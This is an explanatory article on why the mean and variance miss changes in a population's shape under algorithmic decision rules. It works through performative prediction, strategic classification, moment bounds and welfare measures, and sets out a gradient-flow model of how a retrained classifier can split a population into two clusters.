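# What mean and variance miss when an algorithm reshapes a population, and how polarisation can be detected

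## What do a mean and a variance say about a population?

The mean and the variance are the two most common summaries of how a quantity is distributed across a group of people. The mean is the average. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures spread in the same units as the quantity itself, such as points or dollars. Together, the mean and variance describe a population's centre and width but not its shape, so populations with very different shapes can have the same mean and variance.

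This matters when an automated rule scores, ranks or advises many people at once. A *decision rule* is a fixed or retrained procedure that turns data about a person into a score, a ranking or a decision. Banks use such rules to price loans, hospitals to pick patients for follow-up, and online platforms to choose what to show. A decision rule can change both the average outcome and the *population distribution*, which is how a quantity such as a score, an income or an opinion is spread across everyone concerned. People who monitor only the mean and the variance will miss some of those changes.

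### Three populations with the same two numbers

Three populations with different shapes can all have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 13 on a score from 0 to 100. The first is normal (a bell curve). The second consists of two equal halves, one clustered around 38 and the other around 62, each with a standard deviation of 5. In the third, 10% of people cluster around 14 and 90% around 54, again with a standard deviation of 5 in each cluster.

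The match is exact. The variance of a population made up of clusters is the variance inside the clusters plus the variance of the cluster centres around the overall mean. For the even split, that gives 25 + 12² = 169, which is 13 squared. For the third population, it gives 25 + 0.1 × 36² + 0.9 × 4², which is also 169. Many other combinations of cluster centres, sizes and widths would give the same mean and variance.

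| | Normal | Even split | Small low group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Share below 25 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.9% |
| Share below 40 | 22% | 33% | 10% |
| Share between 45 and 55 | 30% | 8% | 49% |
| 5% quantile | 28.6 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| Median | 50 | 50 | 53.3 |

Suppose a lender refuses everyone who scores below 25. In a city of 100,000 people, it refuses about 2,700 under the first distribution, 230 under the second and 9,900 under the third. If the lender raises the cut-off to 40, the order reverses, and the evenly split city has the most refusals while the city with the small low group has the fewest. So someone who knows only the mean and the standard deviation can't rank the three cities by how many people the lender will refuse.

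A *density* is a curve whose height at a given score shows how concentrated people are there, and the area under it between two scores is the share of people in that range. In the table's normal population, about 3.1% of people sit within a one-point band around 50. In the even split, about 0.4% do, compared with 4% in each of the one-point bands around 38 and 62. A *mode*, or peak, is a local maximum of the density. The even split is *bimodal* because it has two modes with a trough between them. Its mean falls at the bottom of the trough, where there are very few people.

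The *cumulative distribution* gives the share of people at or below each score, so the "below 25" row is one point on that curve. A *quantile* is the score below which a given share of people falls. The 5% quantile of the normal population is 28.6, and the median is the 50% quantile. A *tail* is the thin end of a distribution, far from where most people are, and a *tail group* is a small set of people whose outcomes lie there, such as the 10% around 14.

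A *mixture* is a population formed by pooling groups with different distributions. The second and third populations are both mixtures. A mixture can have a single peak. Two equally large normal clusters with the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If the clusters at 38 and 62 moved to 46 and 54 and kept their standard deviation of 5, their peaks would merge into one. Men's and women's heights are the standard example. Their averages differ, but by too little relative to the spread for the pooled distribution to have two peaks.

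The last term is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, describe the *Wasserstein distance* as the minimal effort needed to rearrange one distribution into another. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Gaspard Monge, who asked how to move a pile of earth into a pit of a different shape with the least work. On a one-dimensional scale like a score, the cheapest plan keeps everyone in rank order: the lowest scorer in one population takes the place of the lowest in the other, and so on upwards. The distance is then the average gap between matching quantiles, which equals the area between the two cumulative curves:

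$$W_1(X,Y) = \int_0^1 |F_X^{-1}(q) - F_Y^{-1}(q)|\,dq = \int |F_X(t) - F_Y(t)|\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the cumulative distribution and $F^{-1}$ is the quantile function. Turning the normal population into the even split moves people by 3.2 points on average. Turning it into the third population moves them by 6.0 points on average, and the moves are lopsided. The person at the 5% quantile drops from 28.6 to 14, while the person at the median rises from 50 to 53.3.

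A related distance, $W_2$, averages the squared gaps and then takes the square root. In *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, Peyré (2025) derives a simple formula for two normal distributions, in which the squared distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. An analyst who fitted a normal distribution to each of the three populations and applied this formula would get a distance of zero between every pair, because the fitted distributions would be identical even though the populations are not.

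The Wasserstein distance is also a single number, so it measures how much a population moved but not the pattern of movement. If everyone in the normal population gained 3.2 points, the new population would be 3.2 points from the old one, exactly as far as the even split is. To find the pattern, one has to compare the distributions quantile by quantile.

### How a decision rule changes the people it scores

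A population can change shape under a decision rule because people respond to the rule, because they leave, or because the decision itself changes them.

Responding is the case that theorists have studied most. Examples in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), include loan applicants who change their payment patterns once they know that a model uses them, and a family that buys books because the number of books at home helps predict a student's success. Changing one's data or behaviour to get a better decision is called *strategic response*. It sometimes improves the underlying quality as well as the data, but not always.

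People can also drop out. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe how this could happen with voice assistants, which understand native speakers better than non-native ones. If the non-native speakers stop using the product, the developer collects speech mostly from native speakers, and the next version may work even less well for those who left. The developer may struggle to detect this, because those people no longer supply data.

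Decisions can also change a person directly. In Pagan and colleagues' example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant whom its model rates as risky, and the higher payments make default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models to show that acting on a forecast can make the predicted outcome either less or more likely. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, whereas a forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

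In each case the operator later retrains the model on data from the changed population, and the cycle starts again. The new data may also be incomplete. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to.

*Performative prediction* is the study of predictive models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. Juan Perdomo and co-authors founded the field in 2020, and Kehrenberg and colleagues trace the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" such as "I apologize" does something in the world instead of describing it. The field's central concept is the *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the population that exists after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$ and people react to it. In ordinary machine learning $\mathcal{D}$ is constant, but here it depends on the model, so a model that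 fitted the population well before deployment may fit it badly afterwards.

If the operator keeps retraining, the process may settle. A model is *performatively stable* if it is still the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS}))$$

where the risk is the model's average error on the given population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers. Data collected at such a point give the operator no reason to change the model, yet a different model, facing the different population it would create, might have a lower error. They also point out that an operator now has two ways to predict well. It can learn what people are like, or it can steer them towards being easier to predict.

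The best-known theorem in the field uses the Wasserstein distance. A population is $\epsilon$-sensitive if the Wasserstein distance between the populations that result from any two models is at most $\epsilon$ times the distance between the models' parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the result of Perdomo and co-authors that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the sensitivity is small enough relative to the curvature and smoothness of the error function. This guarantee concerns the model's parameters and average error. The condition limits how far the population moves but not its shape, so retraining can settle on a population with two peaks.

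Whether a theoretical model can produce two peaks depends on its distribution map. One common choice shifts everybody by the same amount. Kehrenberg and colleagues show that this happens when applicants face a linear scoring rule and the cost of changing their data grows with the square of the change. A bell curve then moves along the scale but keeps its shape and variance, so the change in the mean describes the whole effect. If only some people respond in a given period, which the survey treats as a separate case, the population becomes a mixture of those who have moved and those who haven't, and its shape can change.

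Researchers have not settled by observation which assumption is closer to the truth. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that built a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording the population after each one. Most experiments take a fixed real dataset and add an assumed reaction to it. Drivers adjust to a navigation app's forecasts within hours, but loan applicants may take years to adapt to a credit model, so it is also easy to compare the population before and after deployment too early.

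### A split down the middle and a group left behind

In *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows*, Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) simulated a population that tries to get a favourable label from a classifier while the classifier keeps retraining. The population's distribution went from one peak to two, and they wrote that "simplistic metrics such as the mean and variance" would not capture this change. They called the result polarisation. Here the word means that a population gathers around separate and distant clusters, so polarisation depends on degree as well as on the number of peaks.

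The claim can be read in two ways. The modest reading is that nobody can work out from a mean and a variance whether a population has one peak or two, which the three populations above prove. The stronger reading, that someone who tracked the two numbers during the split would notice nothing odd, needs much more evidence. Suppose a single cluster at 50 with a standard deviation of 5 splits into clusters at 38 and 62, each as wide as the original. The overall standard deviation rises from 5 to 13. Anyone monitoring the variance would notice the rise, though they couldn't tell whether the population had split or just spread out. For the standard deviation to stay at 13 throughout, people would have to bunch more tightly within each camp as the camps moved apart. This can happen, but a simulated split doesn't by itself make it likely.

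Conger and colleagues also worry about people in the tails, for whom a model may perform badly even though it does well on average. This is a different problem from the split, but the two are easy to confuse, partly because the third population in the example technically has two peaks as well. Its lower peak is only a ninth as high as the upper one, and a real tail group may have no peak if its members are spread along the bottom of the scale. An even split leaves the middle empty and puts everyone in one of two large groups. With the small low group, there are still people in the middle, and most people score slightly above the overall average, while one in ten scores far below it.

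A check designed to detect one pattern can miss the other. An auditor who looked only at the bottom of the scale would prefer the even split to the bell curve, because its 5% quantile is higher (31.6 against 28.6). An auditor who looked for two camps of similar size could miss the people at 14. A smaller low group also has less effect on the mean and standard deviation. If the clusters stay at 14 and 54 but the lower one shrinks from 10% of the population to 1%, the mean is 53.6 and the standard deviation 6.4, compared with 54 and 5 without the low group. In a city of 100,000, that low group would be a thousand people, on average 40 points below everyone else.

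## When are the mean and variance enough?

If scores follow a normal distribution, the mean and variance determine the whole distribution. Each quantile lies a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean. The 5% quantile is always 1.645 standard deviations below it, which is why the normal population in the earlier example has a 5% quantile of 28.6. The same is true of any other family of distributions with one fixed shape. An analyst who has good reason to assume a particular shape can calculate the share of people below any cut-off from the mean and variance alone.

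For some questions, the mean and variance are enough, whatever the shape of the distribution. Suppose a rule moves each person a tenth of the way from their current score to 100. A population with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 13 then has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 11.7, whether it started with one peak or two. The shape doesn't matter here because the new score is a *linear* function of the old one, that is, a constant plus a fixed multiple of it. The shape also doesn't matter when a forecaster must guess the same score for everybody and wants to minimise the average squared error. The best guess is the mean, and its average squared error is the variance.

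### A limit on every tail

Even when nobody knows the shape, the two numbers limit how many people can be far from average. By Cantelli's inequality, which the mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli published in 1928, at most 1/(1+k²) of people can lie k or more standard deviations below the mean. A two-line proof appears in Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*. Write Z for a person's distance from the mean in standard deviations, so that Z averages 0 and Z² averages 1, and consider the quantity

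$$\left(\frac{1-kZ}{1+k^2}\right)^2$$

It is never negative, and it is at least 1 for everyone with Z at or below −k. Its average over the population is therefore at least the share of such people, and that average is 1/(1+k²).

For k = 2, Cantelli's bound is 20%, while a normal curve puts 2.3% of people that far below the mean. The share reaches 20% only when a fifth of people are exactly two standard deviations below the mean and everyone else is half a standard deviation above it. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 13, that puts 20% of people at 24 and 80% at 56.5. Because such a population is possible, the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, but it is loose for most populations. For the lender with a cut-off of 25, the bound is about 21,300 refusals in a city of 100,000, more than double the number in any of the three example cities. With a cut-off of 40 it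 is 62,800, which is too high to be much use.

A bound like this is useful to someone who has to plan for the worst case. Ion and colleagues took the problem from manufacturing, where engineers want to know the largest share of products that could fall outside the specification.

The same article also gives a tighter bound for populations with a single peak. For k above about 1.3, it is four-ninths of the general bound, or 8.9% at k = 2. In the city with the small low group, 9.8% of people score below 24, which is more than any one-peaked population with that mean and standard deviation could have. The mean, the standard deviation and that one count are therefore enough to prove that the city has more than one peak. In the evenly split city, only 0.1% of people score below 24, so the same check doesn't rule out a single peak.

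### When the variance alone proves a split

When a scale has two ends, the variance alone can prove that a population isn't one-peaked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible variance is 1/4, which occurs when half the people are at each end. *The Maximum Variance of Restricted Unimodal Distributions* (Jacobson, 1969) proves that the maximum for a one-peaked population is 1/9, so a population with a higher variance can't be one-peaked. "One-peaked" here means that the density never falls before the peak and never rises after it. This includes a flat distribution and one with a pile of people exactly at the peak.

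The bound follows from a description of one-peaked distributions that Ion and colleagues take from the mathematician Aleksandr Khintchine. Every such distribution is a blend of flat stretches that all have one end at the peak. In symbols, a score is X = M + UY, where M is the peak, U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y, which is independent of U, is the length and direction of the stretch. Since U averages 1/2 and U² averages 1/3,

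$$\text{Var}(X) = \tfrac{1}{3}E(Y^2) - \tfrac{1}{4}\left(E(Y)\right)^2$$

where E stands for the average. For a given average of Y, the variance is largest when the stretches are as unequal as possible, so every stretch should run all the way to 0 or all the way to 1. If a share p of them run up to 1, the formula becomes

$$\text{Var}(X) = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{pM}{6} + \frac{M^2}{12} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

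This expression curves upwards as M varies, so it is largest when the peak is at one end of the scale. With M = 0 it reduces to p/3 − p²/4, which reaches its maximum of 1/9 at p = 2/3. At this maximum, a third of the population is at 0 and the rest is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Putting the peak at 1 gives the mirror image.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the bound corresponds to a standard deviation of 33.3. A larger standard deviation rules out a single peak, but a smaller one is inconclusive, and the evenly split city's is only 13. Two equal clusters with a standard deviation of 5 each would need centres about 66 points apart to exceed the bound. Clusters that far apart would be close to opposite ends of the scale and obvious without the bound.

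Tighter bounds hold for narrower classes of distributions. Seaman, Odell and Young (1985), in *Maximum variance unimodal distributions*, give a condition under which the maximum variance falls to 1/12, the variance of a flat distribution. *A note on improved variance bounds for certain bounded unimodal distributions* credits Gray and Odell with the earliest result, for symmetric densities whose peak is inside the scale.

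The 1/9 rule doesn't work for star ratings or survey answers. If equal numbers of people give each rating from 1 to 5, the variance is 2. The rule's limit for a scale of length 4 is 16/9, or about 1.8, so an analyst using it would wrongly conclude that this flat population is split. The rule fails because Khintchine's definition of unimodality doesn't fit scores that take only whole-number values. *A Characterization of Discrete Unimodality with Applications to Variance Upper Bounds* (Navard, Seaman and Young, 1993) gives a separate definition and separate bounds for such scores.

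### Predicting the next round

Today's mean and variance may not be enough to predict tomorrow's. For example, a rule might add 5 points to everyone at or above 50 and take 5 points from everyone below. A lender's decisions might work roughly like this if approval improved a borrower's credit record and refusal damaged it. The new mean is 50 plus 5 times the difference between the share of people at or above 50 and the share below. In the normal city and the evenly split city, these shares are equal, so the mean stays at 50. In the city with the small low group, they are 71% and 29%, so the mean rises to 52.1.

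| After one round | Normal | Even split | Small low group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, cut-off at 50 | 50 | 50 | 52.1 |
| Standard deviation, cut-off at 50 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 16.5 |
| Mean, cut-off at 40 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 54.0 |

The normal and evenly split cities keep the same mean only because each is symmetric about 50. If the cut-off is at 40 instead, all three means differ. The mean also doesn't show who gained. In the city with the small low group, the mean rises by 2.1 points while every member of that group loses 5. In the normal city, the mean doesn't move, yet after one round nobody is left between 45 and 55.

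The general difficulty has the name *moment closure*. A *moment* is the average of a power of the scores: the first moment is the mean, and the second, the average square, gives the variance once one knows the mean. A standard example comes from Kuehn (2015), in *Moment Closure*, a review of the subject. Suppose each score drifts at a rate that is a quadratic function of its current value, with coefficients a₀, a₁ and a₂, and also receives random shocks of constant size σ. The first two moments then obey

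$$\frac{dm_1}{dt} = a_0 + a_1 m_1 + a_2 m_2$$

$$\frac{dm_2}{dt} = 2\left(a_0 m_1 + a_1 m_2 + a_2 m_3\right) + \sigma^2$$

Predicting the mean requires the second moment, predicting the second moment requires the third, and so on. If a₂ is zero, the response is linear and the chain stops, which is why linear rules caused no trouble above. Otherwise, tracking more moments doesn't help because, as *On the stupendous beauty of closure* (2009) points out, the added moments depend on still higher ones. *On discretely structured growth models and their moments* (2024) contains a growth model for which exact closure is impossible at every order. A rule with a cut-off doesn't produce this chain, because its effect on the mean depends on the share of people below the cut-off, which no finite set of moments determines.

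Modellers close the chain by cutting it off and guessing the missing moments from the ones they have. They often assume that the population is normal, in which case the mean and variance determine all the other moments. Kuehn doubts this choice when the true distribution is far from normal. He also reports that various closures have consistently agreed well with simulations, although rigorous proofs that they should are rare.

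Two studies from 2026 suggest when the mean and variance are enough. In *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026) modelled a population of simple robots that copy one another's settings. In each pair, the better-performing robot is more likely to be copied. To get a closed set of equations for the mean and variance of the settings, they had to assume a shape for the distribution, usually normal. The resulting predictions compared well with simulations. But the case they solved explicitly has a single best setting, and copying pulls all the robots towards it.

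The other study, *Unit-Circle Moment Closure* (Su and Wang, 2026), followed a particle that random shocks push around a landscape with two valleys. The probability density of its position starts as one narrow bell curve in the left valley and ends as two equal peaks. A standard closure that kept ten moments soon produced a density with negative values, which are meaningless, and keeping more moments made it unstable. The paper's method kept 30 moments and tracked the true density closely. Moments can therefore describe a split, but this method needed many of them, along with exact knowledge of the forces involved, which nobody has for a population of borrowers.

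### Adding skewness and kurtosis

When the mean and variance are not enough, analysts often add skewness and kurtosis. *Skewness* is the average of Z³ and is negative when the long tail is on the low side. *Kurtosis* is the average of Z⁴ and is large when a few people are very far from the mean. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, the evenly split city has 0 and 1.5, and the city with the small low group has −2.1 and 6.7. The two measures therefore distinguish these three populations, and a common test for two peaks, the bimodality coefficient, also uses them.

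Populations for which the repair fails are easy to build. In one city, half the people cluster around 38.6 and half around 61.4, with a standard deviation of 6.2 in each cluster. This gives two clear peaks, with about 3.2% of people per point at each and 1.2% per point in the trough between them. In another city, people are spread evenly between 27.5 and 72.5, with 2.2% per point throughout and no trough. Both cities have a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 13, a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1.8.

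A population with three clusters can have exactly the same four numbers as the normal city. This happens if two-thirds of people cluster around 50 and a sixth around each of 29.2 and 70.8, with a standard deviation of 5 in each cluster.

Longer lists of moments have the same problem. *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem* (2020) presents Hans Richter's 1957 theorem that, for any population and any finite list of its moments, another population has the same moments but only a finite number of distinct scores. The matching population can also be less artificial. *Moment-based approximations of distributions using mixtures*, by Lindsay, Pilla and Basak, shows that a mixture of p normal clusters can match the first 2p moments of a target distribution.

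A list of moments determines the tails of a distribution fairly well, because high powers give more weight to people far from the centre. It gives much less information about the middle, where the trough between two camps would be. Lindsay and Basak (2000), in *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)*, bounded the possible error. Half of a normal population scores at or below the mean. That proportion can be as high as 83% in a population with the same first four moments, and can still be 61% in one with the same first 60. Portnoy (2015), in *Maximizing Probability Bounds Under Moment-Matching Restrictions*, corrected their account of when the bound is attained but agreed that the gaps can be sizable.

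On a scale with two ends, the infinite list of moments determines the distribution, so adding more moments eventually helps. Su and Wang's method rebuilt a three-peaked density from its first 20 moments, while a standard technique given the same 20 missed the narrow peaks. But they used exact moments. In real data, a few people with extreme scores dominate the high moments, which makes the estimates unreliable. Anyone who can compute 20 moments also has the individual scores and could plot them instead.

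### If only total welfare matters

A utilitarian could accept all of this and still deny that the shape of the distribution matters. On the utilitarian view, what counts is how well people's lives go, and a gain in welfare counts equally whoever receives it. For a population of fixed size, ranking outcomes by total welfare is the same as ranking them by mean welfare, so the rest of the distribution is irrelevant. The economist John Harsanyi defended this view by arguing that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone in the population would choose the outcome with the highest mean welfare.

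The argument is valid, but it concerns mean welfare, whereas the operator of a scoring system records points or dollars. Mean income determines mean welfare only if welfare is linear in income, with the same slope for everyone. Most economists think that an extra dollar adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's. If they are right, the utilitarian also needs to know how incomes are spread.

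How much this matters depends on how curved the relationship between score and welfare is. If welfare is a quadratic function of the score, the mean and variance determine mean welfare exactly. For other curves, we can adapt a method from income distributions. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) summarises a distribution by the income that an evaluator would judge just as good if everyone received it. If welfare is the square root of the score, the equivalent scores for the three example cities are 49.1, 49.1 and 48.6, so a utilitarian who looked only at the mean would lose little. But if people who score below 25 lose their homes, mean welfare depends heavily on how many people score below that threshold, and this number differs widely between the three cities.

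The distribution can also matter to a utilitarian because people may care what kind of society they live in. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) works through a model in which each person's welfare depends partly on how opportunities are distributed across the population, so a planner who maximises average welfare has to take that distribution into account.

Other views give priority to the badly off even when welfare is measured correctly. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) describes a planner who applies a concave function, which flattens as welfare rises, to each person's welfare and then averages the results. A more sharply curved function gives more weight to the badly off. In the limit, only the worst-off person counts, which is the philosopher John Rawls's position. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) treats the utilitarian and Rawlsian rankings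 as the two classical examples.

One can also weight people by rank. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) compares two such schemes. In the first, which Kitagawa and Tetenov proposed in 2021, weights decline steadily from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Its best-known case, the Gini welfare function, equals the average lower score across randomly drawn pairs of people. The second scheme averages over the worst-off fraction α of the population and ignores everyone else. If we treat scores as welfare, the schemes give the following results for the example cities.

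| | Normal | Even split | Small low group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gini welfare | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Mean of the worst-off tenth | 27.2 | 31.0 | 14.0 |

Gini welfare ranks the city with the small low group highest, although its worst-off tenth is far worse off than in the other two. This happens because nine-tenths of its people are bunched closely around 54, and only about one random pair in five includes anyone from the low group. So a person who rejects the mean because it can hide a badly-off minority should check whether the replacement can too. Steep enough rank weights would reverse the ordering.

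Kitagawa and Tetenov's scheme may not need much more data than maximising the mean does. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for choosing policies from data, the welfare lost by having only a sample of n people shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as for a policy chosen to maximise the mean.

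## How can a decision rule split one group of people into two?

A rule that shifts everyone's score equally does not change the shape of the distribution. But many lending and benefit decisions use a cut-off, so a few extra points are worth a lot to someone just below it and nothing to someone who has already passed. These different incentives are enough to change the distribution's shape.

### Who moves when there is a cut-off

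Researchers study this situation as *strategic classification*, a game in which a decision maker announces a rule and people then decide whether to change their data. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) reviews the standard setup, in which each person weighs the value of a favourable decision against the effort or expense of the change, and the decision maker tries to anticipate their choices.

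*Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) shows who will move. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, refusal is worth −1, and each point of change in a person's score subtracts c. People who already pass stay where they are, because moving would gain them nothing. Nobody moves part of the way, because a higher score that still leads to refusal also gains them nothing. The only worthwhile move is to the cut-off, and only for people within 2/c of it. The people who respond are therefore in a band just below the cut-off, as *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) also finds, and everyone further down stays where they are.

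Suppose a lender in the normal city approves everyone who scores 60 or more. If raising a score by one point takes 0.2 units of effort and approval is worth 2 units, people will raise their scores by up to 10 points to be approved, so everyone between 50 and 60 moves to exactly 60.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 51.5 |
| Standard deviation | 13 | 13.6 |
| Share from 50 to just under 60 | 28% | 0% |
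| Share approved | 22% | 50% |

The rule has emptied a ten-point stretch in the middle of the scale and more than doubled the approvals, but someone who tracked only the mean and standard deviation would hardly notice.

Real people may misjudge the rule, and *The Double-Edged Sword* describes some who spend effort although they can't reach the boundary and others who spend it although they would have passed anyway. People also differ in how much effort a change takes. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), one group needs half as much effort per step as another and so responds from twice as far away. If half the people in the normal city could move only 5 points, the stretch from 55 to 60 would still empty, but the stretch from 50 to 55 would lose only half its people, and those left there would all be people who could move only 5 points.

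Some people who move really do improve. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) divides the scale into regions where people improve, manipulate their data or do nothing. When improvement is moderately hard, people far below the threshold find it too hard, people somewhat closer choose it, and people near the threshold are drawn to manipulation because it is likely to succeed there. When improvement is very hard, everyone who responds manipulates. The group at the cut-off can therefore include both improvers and manipulators, and scores alone are not enough to distinguish them.

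### A population and a classifier that keep adjusting

In the lending example the rule is fixed and people move once. The model of Conger and colleagues, which produced the simulated split from one peak to two, lets both sides keep adjusting. It has two groups of applicants. Members of the first deserve approval and never change their data. Members of the second don't deserve approval but want it, and their distribution ρ can move along a scale z. The classifier approves a person at z with probability

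$$q(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(bz-x)}}$$

where b sets how steeply the probability rises. Retraining changes x, which determines the cut-off: the probability of approval is one half at z = x/b.

The second group's gain from a position z is

$$f_1(z,x) = -\log(1-q(z)) = \log\left(1+e^{bz-x}\right)$$

This is also the classifier's error on an undeserving person at z, measured by the usual logarithmic loss. Because the group's gain equals the classifier's loss, Conger and colleagues call this the case of competing objectives.

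A penalty for leaving a reference distribution $\tilde\rho$, usually the group's starting distribution, counts against the gain. The penalty is α times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(ρ/$\tilde\rho$) over the group, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. A large α penalises moving heavily. The model can also include peer influence through a function W that draws people together or pushes them apart depending on the distance between them.

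The population moves by *gradient flow*. In ordinary gradient descent, a point takes small steps in whichever direction lowers a cost fastest. Here the moving object is a whole distribution, and the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures the length of a step. People therefore slide along the scale and can't vanish from one place and reappear in another. At each moment the group shifts in the direction that most improves its total gain minus its costs. In one dimension,

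$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left[\rho\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left(f_1(z,x)-\alpha\log\frac{\rho}{\tilde\rho}-W*\rho\right)\right]$$

The expression in round brackets is the net benefit of being at z, where W∗ρ adds up the influence of everyone else. Its slope gives the speed and direction in which people at z move. The outer derivative keeps the total number of people constant, so anyone who leaves one position arrives at a neighbouring one.

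The operator meanwhile retrains by gradient descent on the average error over both groups, plus a penalty of weight β for moving x away from its initial value $x_0$. For the logistic classifier this works out as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \int q\,d\rho-\int(1-q)\,d\bar\rho-\beta(x-x_0)$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the deserving group. The cut-off rises when wrongful approvals outweigh wrongful refusals, and falls when the reverse is true.

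*Coupled Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Min-Max and Cooperative Games* (Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same flow can describe individuals. Each person drifts towards a higher gain, is pulled towards the centre of the reference distribution, and receives random shocks whose size grows with α. No term in the equations depends on where a person started. In the simple cut-off example, a person's starting score determines whether they move, but here chance also helps determine which cluster they end up in.

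### An exact case

Suppose the operator never retrains, so x is fixed, and there is no peer influence. The group then settles at its *best response*, the distribution that gives it the greatest gain net of cost. At that point the net benefit is the same everywhere, so nobody has a reason to move. Setting f₁ − α log(ρ/$\tilde\rho$) equal to a constant and solving for ρ gives

$$\rho(z)\ \propto\ \tilde\rho(z)\left(1+e^{bz-x}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

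Suppose the reference distribution is a standard normal curve with density φ, and α = 1, b = 3 and x = 4.5. The cut-off is then at 1.5, and the best response is proportional to φ(z) + φ(z)e^(3z−4.5). The second term is also a normal curve, because multiplying φ(z) by e^(3z−4.5) moves its centre from 0 to 3 without changing its height or width. The group therefore ends as an equal mixture of two normal clusters, one centred at 0 and the other at 3, with the cut-off midway between them.

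| | Before | After | Normal curve with the same mean and variance as "after" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Share above the cut-off | 6.7% | 50% | 50% |
| Density at 0 | 0.399 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| Density at 1.5 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.221 |
| Density at 3 | 0.004 | 0.202 | 0.157 |

An analyst who knew only the final mean and variance and assumed a normal distribution would put the peak at 1.5, where the true density has its trough. Unlike in the lending example, though, the change is visible in these two statistics, because the standard deviation rises by 80%.

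The trough forms because the original peak loses half its height while a second peak grows on the far side of the cut-off. The density at the cut-off is the same before and after, so the trough isn't caused by people leaving the middle.

Two peaks form because two opposing forces balance at three points. The classifier pushes a person at z upwards with strength 3q(z), an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 far below the cut-off and close to 3 far above it. The reference distribution pulls the person back with strength z, a straight line. The two strengths are equal at about 0.04, 1.5 and 2.96, where the outer points are the peaks and the middle one is the trough. A straight line can cross an S-curve of this kind at most three times, so with a normal reference distribution and no peer influence, this model never produces more than two peaks.

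The cut-off also has to be in the right place for a second peak to appear. If x is 6, the cut-off is at 2, and the formula puts 82% of the group in the cluster at 0 and 18% in the cluster at 3. The overall density then has a shoulder on its right-hand side but no second peak, so counting peaks would not reveal that a sizeable minority has moved up.

The second cluster's position at 3, well past the cut-off, depends on the assumed gain. A person at 3 already has a 98.9% chance of approval, so a real applicant would get almost nothing from going further, but the logarithmic gain keeps rising by about 3 for each extra unit. If people cared about the probability of approval itself, which can't exceed 1, the same calculation with α = 1 would give a single peak close to 0. A limited gain can still produce a split when the penalty for moving is small enough. In a simulation with two attributes per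 person, Conger and colleagues made the gain half the probability of approval and set α to 0.5, and the group again split into two modes.

### Fast and slow retraining

In their main simulations, Conger and colleagues used b = 3, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, with a normal reference distribution and no peer influence, so the split was not caused by people copying or avoiding one another. They ran the model at three relative speeds. Each time, a second peak formed and the final distribution had the same shape, but the population took a different path to it.

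When the population adapted much faster than the classifier, a large part of the group crossed the cut-off. Retraining then raised the cut-off, and some of those who had crossed drifted back to the original peak. When the classifier adapted faster, the second peak grew slowly to its final size. When the two adapted at similar speeds, the second peak overshot its final height, but by less than in the first case. An operator who updates a rule once a year may cause larger swings than one who updates it daily, even if the population ends up with the same distribution either way.

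In further simulations, the operator saw only a sample of people at each step. When the operator updated the classifier gradually, samples of 4 and 40 gave results that looked the same. When the operator refitted it completely at every step, the two sample sizes led to visibly different paths for both the classifier and the population.

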